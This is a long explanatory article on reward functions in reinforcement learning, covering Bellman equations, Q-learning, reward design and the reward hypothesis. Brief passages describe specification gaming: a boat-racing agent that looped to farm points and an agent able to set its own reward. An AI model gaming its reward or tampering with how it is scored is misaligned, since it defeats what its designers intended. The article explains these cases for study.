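# Reward functions in reinforcement learning: why they are taken as given and where reward comes from

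## Reward, return and value in the Bellman equations

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how a system can learn, by trial and error, to collect as much reward as possible. Reward is a number that arrives after each action. A chess program might get 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every earlier move. A robot learning to walk might get, at every instant, a number proportional to how far it has just moved forward. The word "reinforcement" comes from experimental psychology, where, as Barto explains in the handbook chapter *Reinforcement Learning*, it means an event that follows a response and makes that response more likely in the same situation. Engineers and computer scientists took over the idea and called it "reinforcement learning", a term psychologists do not use themselves.

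In supervised learning, each training example comes with its correct answer, whereas a reward only grades the action the system took. It doesn't show which other action would have been better, so the system has to try several and compare. The reward may also come late. For example, a chess program that loses on move 40 may have gone wrong on move 12. Researchers call the task of assigning credit and blame to earlier decisions the credit-assignment problem, and much of the theory deals with it.

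The reward function is the rule that assigns numbers to grade behaviour. Reinforcement learning theory takes this rule as given and focuses on finding the behaviour that scores best under it.

### Agent, environment and reward function

The agent is the learner, and the environment is everything outside it that responds to its actions. At each step t, the agent observes the state sₜ, a description of the current situation, and chooses an action aₜ. One step later, it receives a reward rₜ₊₁, which is a real number, and enters a new state sₜ₊₁. Both the reward and the new state can depend on chance. The agent chooses actions according to its policy π, where π(a|s) is the probability that it takes action a in state s, and it learns by changing this policy.

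To prove anything about this loop one needs a model of it, and the usual model is the Markov decision process. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a Princeton dissertation, gives the standard definition, which has five elements:

- a set of states;
- a set of actions;
- transition probabilities P(s′|s,a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- a reward function R(s,a,s′), the number that the agent receives for that transition;
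- a discount factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, which fixes how much later rewards count.

"Markov" means that, given the current state and action, the earlier history makes no difference to what comes next. Many authors write the reward as R(s,a), leaving out the state in which the step ends, and Ding treats the two forms as interchangeable.

In this definition, R is separate from P. Without R, the definition still fully describes what each action does, but not which outcomes are better. Some textbooks combine the two into one function that gives the joint probability of the next state and the next reward, which makes the reward look like another event in the environment. This differs only in notation, since the joint function determines both P and the expected reward for each transition.

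The definition also puts almost no restriction on what R measures. Barto allows any scalar signal that evaluates the agent's behaviour. It might indicate only success, only failure, or the energy the agent is using at each moment, and a designer can combine several such criteria into a weighted sum. Whether every goal fits into a single number is disputed. The reward function is the rule, and the reward signal is the stream of numbers that the agent actually receives. The signal matches the function by definition in the mathematics, but it can differ from the function in a machine with sensors and software.

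An agent that maximised each reward separately would often do badly, because an action that pays now can close off better rewards later. The quantity to maximise is therefore the return, the sum of all the rewards from now on, with later ones discounted:

G = rₜ₊₁ + γ rₜ₊₂ + γ² rₜ₊₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward that comes ten steps later than another counts for about 35% as much. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts, and as γ approaches 1 the agent gives more weight to later rewards. Barto's reason for discounting is that it is mathematically the simplest way to handle an interaction with no fixed end. If no reward exceeds some bound in absolute value, the return cannot exceed that bound divided by 1 − γ, so the infinite sum stays finite. For tasks that always finish, such as games, γ can be 1, and some work replaces the discounted sum with the average reward per step. The researcher chooses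 which version to use as part of stating the problem, as with R, and the agent does not discover it.

The value function V^π(s) is the expected return if the agent starts in state s and follows policy π from then on. A second version, Q^π(s,a), is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in state s and then follows π. Reward and value are different in kind in this theory, although ordinary English uses the words almost as synonyms. Someone assigns the reward, and the value is then computed from the reward, the transitions, the discount factor and the policy.

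### The Bellman equations

The return has a simple property that makes the computation possible. The return from now on equals the next reward plus γ times the return from the next step on. Taking the expected value of both sides gives the Bellman equation for a fixed policy:

V^π(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) ( R(s,a,s′) + γ V^π(s′) )

The equation is easiest to read from the inside out. R(s,a,s′) is the reward for one transition. V^π(s′) is the value of the state where the transition ends, and γ discounts it because it lies one step in the future. The sum over s′ averages over the states the action might lead to, weighted by their probabilities. The sum over a averages over the actions, weighted by how often the policy picks them. The value of a state is therefore the expected reward on the next step plus the discounted expected value of the next state.

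V^π can be solved for even though it appears on both sides of the Bellman equation. There is one equation for each state, so an environment with n states gives n linear equations in n unknowns, which have exactly one solution when γ is below 1. The rewards are the only constant terms in these equations, so if R is zero everywhere, every state has value zero, whatever the transition probabilities.

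This equation evaluates a policy that someone has already chosen. To find the best policy one replaces the average over actions with a maximum. The result is the Bellman optimality equation, where V∗(s) is the largest expected return that any policy can achieve from s:

V∗(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) ( R(s,a,s′) + γ V∗(s′) )

Everything inside the sum is as before. The maximum at the front selects the action with the best combination of immediate reward and discounted future value. The same equation for state–action pairs is

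Q∗(s,a) = Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) ( R(s,a,s′) + γ maxₐ′ Q∗(s′,a′) )

where a′ is the action that the agent will take in the next state. The maximum makes these equations nonlinear and harder to solve, but a solution is worth a lot. An agent that knows V∗ and the transitions can act optimally by looking a single step ahead, because V∗ already sums up everything further off. An agent that knows Q∗ does not even need the transitions: it picks the action with the largest number. When the states and actions are finite in number, at least one optimal policy is of a very simple sort, with one fixed action for each state and no randomness.

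The equations are named after Richard Bellman, a mathematician who began studying multistage decision problems in the summer of 1949 at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in Santa Monica that worked for the US Air Force. Dreyfus, in *Richard Bellman on the Birth of Dynamic Programming*, collects the account of those years from Bellman's autobiography, including his claim that he chose the name "dynamic programming" to hide mathematical research from a Secretary of Defense who could not stand the word "research". Bellman (1954), in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, defined a policy as a sequence of decisions and an optimal policy as the most advantageous one "according to some preassigned criterion". The classical method was to list every possible sequence and compare the returns, which becomes impractical after a moderate number of stages. Bellman instead sought a rule that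 gives the next decision from the current state. He justified this with the principle of optimality: whatever the first decision was, the remaining decisions must be optimal for the state it led to. One of his examples concerns two gold mines and a single delicate machine, which on each use either extracts a fixed fraction of one mine's gold or breaks for good. His equation compares the mines by adding the gold expected immediately to the most that can be expected from what is left. The problem statement specifies that gold is the thing to maximise, and Bellman was aware that the objective was given in this way. In a passage that Dreyfus reprints, he remarked that the control theory of the time tacitly presupposed "that we know both the objective and the duration" of the process, and that for the problems of society "we don't even know how to make our objectives reasonably precise".

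### A world with two states

A small example shows how much depends on the reward function. Suppose there are two states, A and B, and two actions. "Stay" leaves the agent where it is, and "move" always takes it to the other state. Each step that begins in A earns a reward of 0, each step that begins in B earns 1, and γ is 0.9.

If the agent stays in B forever, it earns 1 at every step, so the value v of B satisfies v = 1 + 0.9v, which gives v = 10. Moving from A to B earns 0 and puts the agent in a state worth 10 one step later, so the move is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. These are the optimal values, V∗(B) = 10 and V∗(A) = 9. They solve the optimality equation because the other action in each state is worth less. Leaving B is worth 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1, and staying in A for one more step is worth 0 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. The best policy is therefore to move when in A and stay when in B.

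For comparison, an agent that tosses a fair coin at every step gets a value of 5.5 in B and 4.5 in A. These values satisfy the fixed-policy equation. The average value of the next state is 5, so the value of A is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and the value of B is higher by its reward of 1.

If the two rewards are swapped and nothing else changes, the same arithmetic gives A a value of 10 and B a value of 9. The best policy is then to stay in A and move out of B, which was the worst possible policy under the original rewards. If both rewards are zero, every policy has a value of zero in both states, so every policy is optimal, including choosing actions at random.

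| Reward in A | Reward in B | V∗(A) | V∗(B) | Best action in A | Best action in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9 | 10 | move | stay |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 9 | stay | move |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | either | either |

The transitions are identical in all three rows, so someone who knew exactly what "stay" and "move" do, but nothing else, could not tell which row applied.

A state's value can change even when the rewards stay fixed. In the first row, A has a reward of 0 and a value of 9, all of which comes from B being one step away. If "move" works only half the time and otherwise leaves the agent in A, the value of A drops to about 8.2. If the agent can no longer get from A to B at all, it drops to 0. Lowering the discount factor also reduces the values. At γ = 0.5, the values of B and A are 2 and 1. At γ = 0, they are 1 and 0, and every policy is optimal again because the next reward depends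 only on the agent's current state.

Value iteration, the most basic method of dynamic programming, can solve the equations in problems too large to solve by inspection. It starts from an arbitrary guess at the values and repeatedly puts the current guess into the right-hand side of the optimality equation to get the next one. In the first version of the example, if both values start at zero, the first sweep gives 0 for A and 1 for B, the second gives 0.9 and 1.9, and the third gives 1.71 and 2.71. B's value rises first because of its own reward, and A's rises one sweep later because it depends on B's. After fifty sweeps, both values are within 0.06 of the exact solution, which is 9 for A and 10 for B.

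Ding lists the inputs of value iteration as the transition model, the reward function, the discount factor and a tolerance that determines when to stop, and goes through the proof that it converges. The proof shows that applying one sweep to any two guesses at the values shrinks the largest gap between them by at least a factor of γ, so repeated sweeps draw all guesses towards a single solution. The same rewards appear in both sweeps, so they cancel when one sweep is subtracted from the other. Convergence at this rate is therefore guaranteed for every bounded reward function, however absurd.

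### Where the reward enters Q-learning

Value iteration needs the transition probabilities, and an agent in an unfamiliar environment does not have them. Q-learning, which Watkins proposed in 1989, does without. The agent keeps a table with one estimate Q(s,a) for each state and action. Each time it takes an action a in a state s, receives a reward r and arrives in a state s′, it changes one entry of the table:

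Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α ( r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) )

The arrow means "replace the old number with". The step size α, a small positive number, determines how far the entry moves. The bracket holds the temporal-difference error, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the new state, minus the old entry, which was the agent's prediction. The entry goes up if the step went better than predicted and down if it went worse.

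In the two-state world, let every entry start at 0 and let α be 0.5. The agent is in B, stays, and receives 1. The new entry for staying in B is

0 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0) = 0.5

Later the agent moves from A to B. The reward is 0, but the best entry for B is now 0.5, so the entry for moving out of A becomes 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0) = 0.225. The agent has never received a reward for being in A, and the estimate has risen only because A leads to B.

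The reward enters the update only as r. The other numbers in the bracket are γ and the agent's earlier estimates, and the environment otherwise supplies only the next state. So r connects the values in the table to the task. If the table started with all zeros and every reward were 0, no entry would ever change.

The update adjusts the agent's value estimates to fit the rewards and never adjusts the rewards. Suppose that after long practice the agent's entry for staying in B has settled at the correct value, 10. A faulty sensor then delivers a reward of 0 instead of 1. The update gives 10 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 10 − 10) = 9.5, so the algorithm has changed a correct estimate to fit a wrong reward. It has no step that checks the reward, and no other quantity to check it against. If the fault is permanent and swaps the rewards of A and B, the agent will in time learn to leave B and stay in A, which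 is optimal for the rewards it receives.

The convergence theorem also places no condition on what the reward stands for. Ding states that, in a finite environment with discounting, the table converges to Q∗ with probability one if the rewards are bounded, the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate (their sum must be infinite and the sum of their squares finite). The Q∗ in the theorem is the one for whatever rewards the agent receives.

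The requirement to try everything matters in practice because an agent that begins in A with a table of zeros and always stays there would receive 0 forever, find its predictions confirmed at each step, and never learn that B exists. Barto suggests letting the agent choose at random some of the time. The agent then gives up some reward in the short run, and it is an old problem in the field how to balance exploring against using what the agent already knows. More exploration improves the agent's estimates of value but does not test whether the rewards themselves are right.

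Other families of algorithms are structured differently but treat the reward in the same way. In an actor–critic method, the actor holds the policy, and the critic estimates values and grades each action by whether it led to a better or worse state than expected. Barto describes an early version that learned to balance a simulated pole on a cart. His diagram labels the critic's output "internal reward", which is slightly misleading. That signal comes from value estimates, and the critic learns those from the ordinary reward that the environment supplies. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy's parameters directly, making an action more probable in proportion to the return that follows it. In REINFORCE, the simplest of them, that return is the discounted sum of the rewards the agent received, so reversing the sign of every reward would reverse each adjustment.

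An agent that plans ahead needs to predict both where an action will lead and what reward it will bring, so it may learn a model of the reward function R from experience. This model is another estimate, and the algorithm adjusts it when its predictions differ from the rewards the agent receives.

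## Why reinforcement learning takes the reward as an input

Every algorithm described so far changes its estimates or its policy to fit the reward, and none has a step for checking whether the reward is right. Researchers set the problem up this way for several reasons. Some are good, though they tend to justify only a weaker version of the convention.

### Theorems that hold for any reward

The convergence proofs hold for any bounded reward, so the same theorem covers a chess program and a model of a hungry rat. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) describe the theory as "completely insensitive to the source of rewards" apart from this bound, and consider this a strength. Psychologists who think of reward as the reduction of a bodily drive can use the same equations as those who study addictive drugs, which are rewarding but meet no bodily need. *Darwin Mobile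 Agent* (2026) still takes this approach. It defines the reward function as a map from the agent's history and latest action to a number, and makes "no assumptions about the source of the reward", which may lie in the environment or in the agent.

Singh and colleagues also call this generality a weakness, because it puts off the question of what rewards are. The generality is also narrower than it looks. The Q-learning theorem describes only the limit of endless practice, and two reward functions with the same optimal policy can differ enormously in how long learning takes. If the only nonzero reward lies at a goal that random wandering almost never reaches, the agent has nothing to learn from. Minsky named this the "plateau problem" in 1961, as Sutton and Barto note in the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* (second edition, 2018).

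The theorems also assume that the agent receives a number at every step. Mathewson (2024), in *The Reward Problem*, points out that most research assumes any environment the agent might enter will provide a meaningful reward, usually because a person has programmed one. Mathewson separates the question of how to optimise a given reward efficiently from the question of where the reward comes from, and a proof that holds for every reward function helps answer only the first.

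### One score for many algorithms

A fixed reward outside the agent lets researchers compare agents by the same measure. If two agents play the same game for the same score, researchers can tell which one learned to play better. Mathewson argues that this comparison would be impossible if each agent had its own reward function.

The argument supports evaluating the agent against a fixed standard, but the agent doesn't have to learn from that standard. A researcher can train an agent on one reward and score it on another. The thesis *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) uses one symbol for the task's original reward and another for the reward that a designer writes. Singh and colleagues likewise used a separate fitness score to rank agents that had learned from different reward functions.

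Comparison also depends on researchers publishing the whole task. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) examined ten papers that applied reinforcement learning to driving. Only one thoroughly described the reward function, the discount factor, the conditions that end an episode and the length of a time step. The reviewers had to write to the other nine research teams for the missing details.

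The choice of rewards and discounting can decide what the agent learns. In one of Sutton and Barto's exercises, a robot in a maze receives 1 for escaping and 0 at all other times, with no discounting. It never gets better at escaping, because an escape after ten steps gives the same return as one after ten thousand. A discount factor below 1 would give faster escapes a higher return, and so would a reward of −1 per step. In one version of the textbook's pole-balancing task, the agent receives 1 for every step the pole stays up, without discounting. In another, it receives −1 whenever the pole falls, with discounting. Keeping the pole up as long as possible maximises the return in both versions, but their scores are not comparable.

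Taking the reward as given causes the fewest problems where someone has already written a score. In Cart Pole, the standard software version of the balancing task, the reward is a few lines of the environment's code. As Mathewson points out, people decided what counted as good and programmed it, but the reward looks like a feature of the world because researchers download it with the environment. People had to decide how to define the reward even for Go. AlphaGo's developers rewarded a win with 1 and a loss with −1, but rule sets for Go disagree in rare cases, so they had to adopt one that gives a computable result for any game.

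A ready-made score may also measure something other than what the researcher wants. OpenAI's *faulty reward functions* describes a boat-racing game. OpenAI used the game's score as the reward, assuming it would reflect finishing the race. The trained boat instead circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets as they reappeared, and scored higher than any boat that completed the course normally.

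*The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) points out that most research in the field aims to find techniques for real-world problems, not to build superhuman players of video games. Outside the simulator, there is no ready-made score. As Mathewson puts it, "we do not program the world". The availability of game scores helps explain why the field began taking the reward as given, but it is a weaker reason to keep doing so.

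### Ends and means

Reinforcement learning inherited Markov decision processes from decision theory and stochastic control, as Barto notes, and in both fields the objective is part of the problem statement. A control engineer chooses a quantity to minimize, such as fuel burned plus a penalty for missing the target, and then calculates the steering that minimizes it. Similarly, utility theory takes a person's preferences as given, and the task is to work out which choices fit them.

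Reinforcement learning is closer to control than to utility theory. A utility function summarises preferences that already exist, so a wrong one will predict the wrong choices. Reinforcement learning instead starts with the reward and trains the agent's choices to fit it. If the trained agent pursues its reward faithfully, nobody can tell from its behaviour that the reward was written wrongly.

Sutton and Barto advise designers to use the reward to tell the agent "what you want it to achieve, not how you want it achieved". A chess program should be rewarded for winning, not for taking pieces, because if it were rewarded for taking pieces, it might find a way to do so and still lose the game. Hints about how to reach the goal belong in the agent's initial policy or value estimates.

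Putting a hint in the reward, rather than in the initial estimates, can change which policy is best. In the two-state world, suppose the designer wants the agent to settle in B, where each step earns 1, and wants to encourage it to leave A. One way is to start the table entry for moving out of A at 5 instead of 0. The agent will try the move sooner, and further learning will correct the entry, so the hint has no effect on the final values. The other way is to add a bonus of 1 to the reward for every move. With γ at 0.9, staying in B forever is still worth 10, but shuttling between the two states is now worth about 15.3 to an agent that starts in B. The best policy is then to shuttle forever and spend half the time in A, because the bonus is part of the goal and further learning won't remove it.

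Near the end of the book, Sutton and Barto qualify their rule. Because real agents have limited time, computing power and information, they can sometimes get closer to the designer's goal by learning from a reward that represents a different goal. The best reward then depends on how the agent learns.

### The boundary between agent and environment

If reward is an input, it has to come from outside the agent. Sutton and Barto treat anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment (second edition of their textbook, p. 50). The boundary between agent and environment is therefore usually inside the body. A robot's motors, joints and sensors belong to the environment, as do an animal's muscles, skeleton and sense organs. The agent can send commands to a motor, but it cannot arbitrarily choose how the motor responds.

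The rule applies regardless of how much the agent knows. An agent may understand its environment completely and still face a hard task, just as a person can know exactly how a Rubik's cube works without being able to solve it.

Sutton and Barto treat anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as outside the agent, and they apply this rule to reward. They presume that animals and machines compute their rewards inside their own bodies, but they place the computation outside the agent "because it defines the task facing the agent". The agent can influence its rewards by acting, but it must not be able to set them directly.

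Suppose the two-state world had a third action, "write", which leaves the agent where it is and sets the next reward to 1. Both states would then have an optimal value of 10, and an agent in A would have no reason to go to B. If "write" could produce any number, there would be no best policy, because a larger number would always be available. So the task is well defined only if the rule holds.

The rule also applies to rewards that depend on the agent's own computation. *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation* (2025) considers a controller that turns a solar panel to follow the sun. Computing uses energy that could otherwise go to the grid, so the proposed reward counts both the energy gathered and the energy used for computing. The controller can raise this reward by computing less, but it cannot change how the reward is calculated, so the reward still lies outside it.

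But the rule only specifies how to draw the model and doesn't protect the machinery that computes the reward. If a program can access the memory that holds its reward, it has an action that the modeller left out. Sutton and Barto also allow the boundary between agent and environment to vary with the purpose of the analysis. For someone driving a car, the actions could be muscle twitches, pressure on the pedals, torques on the tyres or choices of destination. Their lecture slides add that an agent in this sense is not like a whole animal or robot, which consists of many such agents and other components.

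### Where the critic sits

The usual diagram of reinforcement learning shows none of this. It has one box for the agent and one for the environment, with the reward arriving from the environment, and it is easy to read the second box as the world around the body. Singh and colleagues call this picture "seriously misleading" for anyone who wants to relate the theory to animals. The picture implies that a critic, their term for whatever evaluates behaviour and issues the reward, sits out in the world. (This is not the critic of an actor–critic method.)

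Singh and colleagues' diagram splits the environment in two. The external environment sends sensations to the organism. The internal environment consists of the animal's systems other than the learning agent. It supplies the agent with states and contains the critic, which produces the rewards. The agent's decisions pass back through the internal environment and come out as actions. On this view, all of an animal's rewards come from inside it, for example from its dopamine system, and Singh and colleagues see no use in sorting them into internal and external ones.

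This account corrects the earlier picture but is consistent with the boundary rule, and Barto co-wrote both. The textbook also compares the reward to a signal generated inside an animal's brain. The equations stay the same because the internal environment is still part of the environment, but a model has to include internal conditions such as hunger. The same food can be very rewarding to a hungry animal and hardly rewarding to a full one, so unless the state includes hunger, the reward is not a function of the state and the action.

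Other critics object to placing reward in the environment in the first place. The author of the blog post *Can Intrinsic Rewards Save RL?* shares this unease and credits the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg, along with Hadi Vafaii, with putting it better. The two-state world supports their side, since its transitions were the same whichever state carried the reward. Whoever set up the problem put the 1 in B. (Whether some richer set of facts could settle the number is a further question.)

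The objection does not affect the theorems, since the Bellman equations are the same wherever one places R. It does apply to the usual description of reward as something the environment provides. Sutton and Barto write that rewards "are basically given directly by the environment", and the diagram in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introductory text, still shows the environment returning the reward together with the next state. This is literally true for a benchmark, where the reward is in the code, but a robot in a kitchen gets no reward from its environment unless someone has built a device to compute it, and the usual description omits that person.

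In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) criticise two related habits among researchers: concentrating on modelling environments rather than agents, and treating learning as finding the solution to a task rather than as adaptation. Taking the reward as given encourages both, because an agent that is given a task and its reward only has to solve the task.

### Who chooses the reward

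Another complaint is that the field neglects the choice of reward, and that its textbooks give the subject a few paragraphs and devote the rest to maximisation. The second edition of Sutton and Barto's textbook has about 480 pages of main text. A section on goals and rewards takes up a little over a page, on pages 53 and 54, and "Designing Reward Signals", in the final chapter, runs from page 469 to page 472. Together they make up about one page in a hundred, so "a few paragraphs" is slightly unfair but the proportion is about right.

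Sutton and Barto call reward design "a critical part of any application of reinforcement learning" and admit that in practice it is often an informal search. The designer tries a signal, watches the agent learn too slowly or learn the wrong thing, adjusts the signal and tries again. Sutton and Barto also discuss better methods, including inferring a reward from an expert's behaviour and automating the search.

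The natural defence of taking the reward as given is that it divides the labour. Structural engineers have a theory of how to make a bridge stand up, and nobody faults it for leaving out where to build the bridge. A theory of maximising reward can likewise leave out how to choose the reward, provided that someone else works on that.

Some researchers now study how to specify the reward function. The thesis *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reviews two families of methods, one that gives the learning algorithm several reward components instead of a single total and one that learns the reward function from other kinds of supervision. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) cites work on having language models write reward functions, learning reward functions from people's preferences, and measuring how well a reward matches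 what its user wants.

Everyday practice gives the defence less support. The 2024 thesis describes reward design as traditionally manual and iterative, and as slow and costly because each revision means retraining an agent. Eight of the driving papers describe how their reward functions were designed. In all eight cases, the researchers wrote a weighted sum of features, then adjusted the weights or the features by hand until the trained policy satisfied them. The reviewers knew of no research on the consequences of working this way. Eight papers from one field is a small sample, but informal conversations led the reviewers to suspect that the practice is common elsewhere.

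Trial and error also blurs the division of labour between choosing the reward and learning to maximise it. A designer who changes the reward because the trained car drove badly is fitting it to one learning algorithm as well as to the goal of driving well. A different algorithm, trained on the same reward, may find a way to score highly that the first one did not. The designer therefore has to know a good deal about the algorithm that will maximise the reward.

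## Which goals a reward function can express

A designer who keeps adjusting a reward until the agent behaves well assumes that some reward function would capture the goal. The reward hypothesis extends this assumption to every goal. According to Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook, proposed it in 2004. It holds that any goal or purpose can be adequately described as getting the highest expected total of a "received scalar signal". The signal is the reward, and "scalar" means a single number. One goal that no reward function captures would refute the hypothesis, but whether a given goal does so depends on what counts as a goal and what counts as capturing it.

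In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton (2021) propose that maximising reward is enough to produce most or all of the abilities that researchers study in natural and artificial intelligence, including perception, language and social intelligence. This claim is about what abilities an agent develops by pursuing a reward, whereas the reward hypothesis is about which goals a reward can express. Either could be true without the other. For example, some goals might have no reward function even if maximising a suitable reward produced every kind of intelligence.

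### Goals as preferences over histories

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) aims to find the exact conditions a goal must meet for the reward hypothesis to hold. It treats a goal as a set of preferences over histories, which are finite sequences of observations and actions. Because chance affects which history occurs, the preferences compare probability distributions over histories. Each distribution can be thought of as a lottery, such as a 70% chance of one history and a 30% chance of another. The preferences don't refer to the environment, which only limits the lotteries the agent can bring about. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some time onwards, the holder of the goal finds the lottery it produces at least as good as the one the other policy produces.

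The reward r(t) is Markov, meaning that it depends only on the latest transition t (one observation and one action) and not on earlier history. The discount γ(t) may also vary with the transition, from 0 to 1, so the same formula covers discounted sums, averages and tasks that end. The reward hypothesis is then the precise claim that for every goal, there are an r and a γ that rank policies exactly as the goal does.

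Whether this is true depends on five axioms:

- Completeness: the holder can compare any two lotteries. Someone may be indifferent between an apple and a banana, but may not lack a view.
- Transitivity: preferences don't go in circles. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana and a banana to chocolate also prefers an apple to chocolate.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same chance of a third doesn't change which is better. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers "apple on heads, chocolate on tails" to "banana on heads, chocolate on tails", however the coin is weighted.
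- Continuity: if a banana ranks between an apple and chocolate, some weighted coin that pays an apple on heads and chocolate on tails is exactly as good as a banana.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same transition in front of two lotteries multiplies the difference between them by γ(t). If γ(t) is 0.9 for a minute in a queue, then queuing first leaves nine tenths of the gap between the apple and the banana.

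All but temporal γ-indifference come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility. Those four axioms hold if and only if there is a utility function u, which assigns a number to each history, such that the holder of the preferences always prefers the lottery with the higher expected u. They are enough to define a kind of reward, the increase in utility from each transition, but this reward might depend on everything that happened before the transition. Temporal γ-indifference removes that dependence.

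The axiom has to describe differences in strength of preference without using numbers, because the numbers are what the theorem is meant to deliver. Bowling and colleagues express it as indifference between two mixtures:

q (t·A) + (1 − q) B ∼ q (t·B) + (1 − q) A

The weight q is 1/(1 + γ(t)), t·A means the transition t followed by the lottery A, and ∼ means that the holder is indifferent. When γ(t) is 1, q is one half, and someone who will get an apple or a banana on a fair coin toss doesn't mind which one they would have to queue for.

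The Markov reward theorem states that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if some r and γ represent them through a utility function with

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

for every transition t and history h. This is the property of the return that led to the Bellman equation. If the queue has a reward of −1, an apple 10 and a banana 6, then queuing for an apple is worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8 and queuing for a banana 4.4. The gap has shrunk from 4 to 3.6.

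To prove this, we set the utility of the empty history to 0 and let r(t) be the utility of t on its own. Substituting h for A and the empty history for B, taking the expected utility of both sides, and multiplying by 1 + γ(t) gives the equation above. In the other direction, subtracting the utilities of two histories that both begin with t cancels r(t) and leaves γ(t) times the difference between the utilities of what follows t in each.

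The resulting reward is unique except for its unit of measurement. Bowling and colleagues also give an algorithm that constructs the reward and the discount by querying the preferences. If one transition is worth 10 and the same transition twice in a row is worth 19, its discount must be 0.9. Researchers usually choose the discount when they state the problem, but here it is part of the goal. The theorem neither confirms nor refutes the hypothesis, and the dispute is now about whether goals have to satisfy the axioms.

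### Alice's task and Bob's reward

Two years earlier, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, had asked a narrower question. They fixed an environment with finitely many states and imagined a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind for a learner, Bob. Bob maximises whatever reward he receives, so Alice has to turn her task into a reward function. Her task can take three forms:

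- a set of acceptable policies;
- a partial ordering of policies, which may rank some as great, some as good and some as bad, and leave the rest unranked;
- a partial ordering of trajectories, the sequences of states and actions that Bob might go through.

A reward function expresses the task if the values or returns it gives from the starting state fall in the order that Alice wants.

Alice needs to do more than name the best policy. On a grid with a goal and a fire, "reach the goal as quickly as possible" doesn't specify that walking into the fire is worse than standing still. Naming only one policy also makes the problem too easy. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that a Markov reward can make any policy optimal if it has one fixed action for each state. Alice can simply give a reward of 1 for that action and 0 for the others. Skalse and Abate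 want the reward to rank all policies correctly, because in a complex environment the learner will rarely find the best one.

For each form of task, Abel and colleagues found cases that no Markov reward expresses. Their main example has two states, left and right, and two actions, 1 and 2. Either action takes Bob to the other state. Alice wants Bob to take each action in exactly one state. The acceptable policies are action 1 on the left with action 2 on the right, and the reverse. The other two policies are unacceptable because they take the same action in both states.

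Suppose a reward makes both acceptable policies optimal. One takes action 1 on the left and the other takes action 2, so both actions must be optimal there. By the same reasoning, both are optimal on the right. A policy that takes only optimal actions is optimal, so all four policies are optimal.

No compromise works either, because the acceptable policies can't both beat both of the unacceptable ones. Let L₁ and L₂ be the rewards for the two actions on the left, and R₁ and R₂ the rewards for those on the right. Starting from the left, the acceptable policies have returns proportional to L₁ + γR₂ and L₂ + γR₁, and the unacceptable ones have returns proportional to L₁ + γR₁ and L₂ + γR₂. Both pairs have the same total, but the acceptable pair would need a higher total if each of its policies beat both of the others. With γ at 0.9, Alice might give a reward of 0.9 for action 1 on the left,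 1 for action 1 on the right and nothing for action 2. Both acceptable policies then score 0.9 on this scale, but always taking action 1 scores 1.8.

A more natural task of the same kind is to keep moving in one direction across a grid, whichever direction that is. If the state is only Bob's position, a reward cannot favour continuing in the same direction, because the state doesn't record which way he was moving. Adding the last action to the state solves this. Bowling and colleagues trace the two-state failure to temporal γ-indifference, under which an earlier transition can shrink the gap in value between two continuations but not reverse it. The two-state task requires a reversal, because action 2 on the right is better after action 1 on the left and worse after action 2 on the left.

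To see how common it is for a task to have no reward function that expresses it, Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions, and tested 200 sets for each setting. In nearly every setting, some sets couldn't be expressed by any reward function, and fewer could be as the acceptable policies became less alike. So the failures also occur outside specially built examples. But people's goals aren't random, so the experiment can't show how often a real designer would meet the problem.

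Alice can at least find out in advance whether her task has a reward function. The value of a policy is a weighted sum of the rewards, and each weight is the expected number of times the policy takes a given action in a given state, with later visits discounted. If Alice knows the environment, she can calculate these weights, so each requirement that one policy beat another becomes a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. She can then use linear programming to find rewards that satisfy all the inequalities, or to show that none exist, in time polynomial in the size of the problem. If her task is a set of acceptable policies, she only needs to compare them with the unacceptable policies that differ from one of them in a single state.

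Abel and colleagues tried this on the grid with the fire, where Bob slips 35% of the time. Alice accepted only two policies, both extremely cautious near the fire. Q-learning soon found one of them with the constructed reward, but with the usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it learned slightly different behaviour.

The work involved is somewhat harder than "polynomial" suggests. Alice must know the transition probabilities, which are unknown in most applications. Her list of policies can also be very long, since 20 states and three actions allow about 3.5 billion. If the rewards can take only finitely many values, such as 0 and 1, the problem becomes NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly.

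### One task in several environments

Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a reward function in each of several environments but no single one that works in all of them, even when the environments share the same states and actions. A designer who doesn't know which environment the agent will face may therefore be unable to write a reward function for the task.

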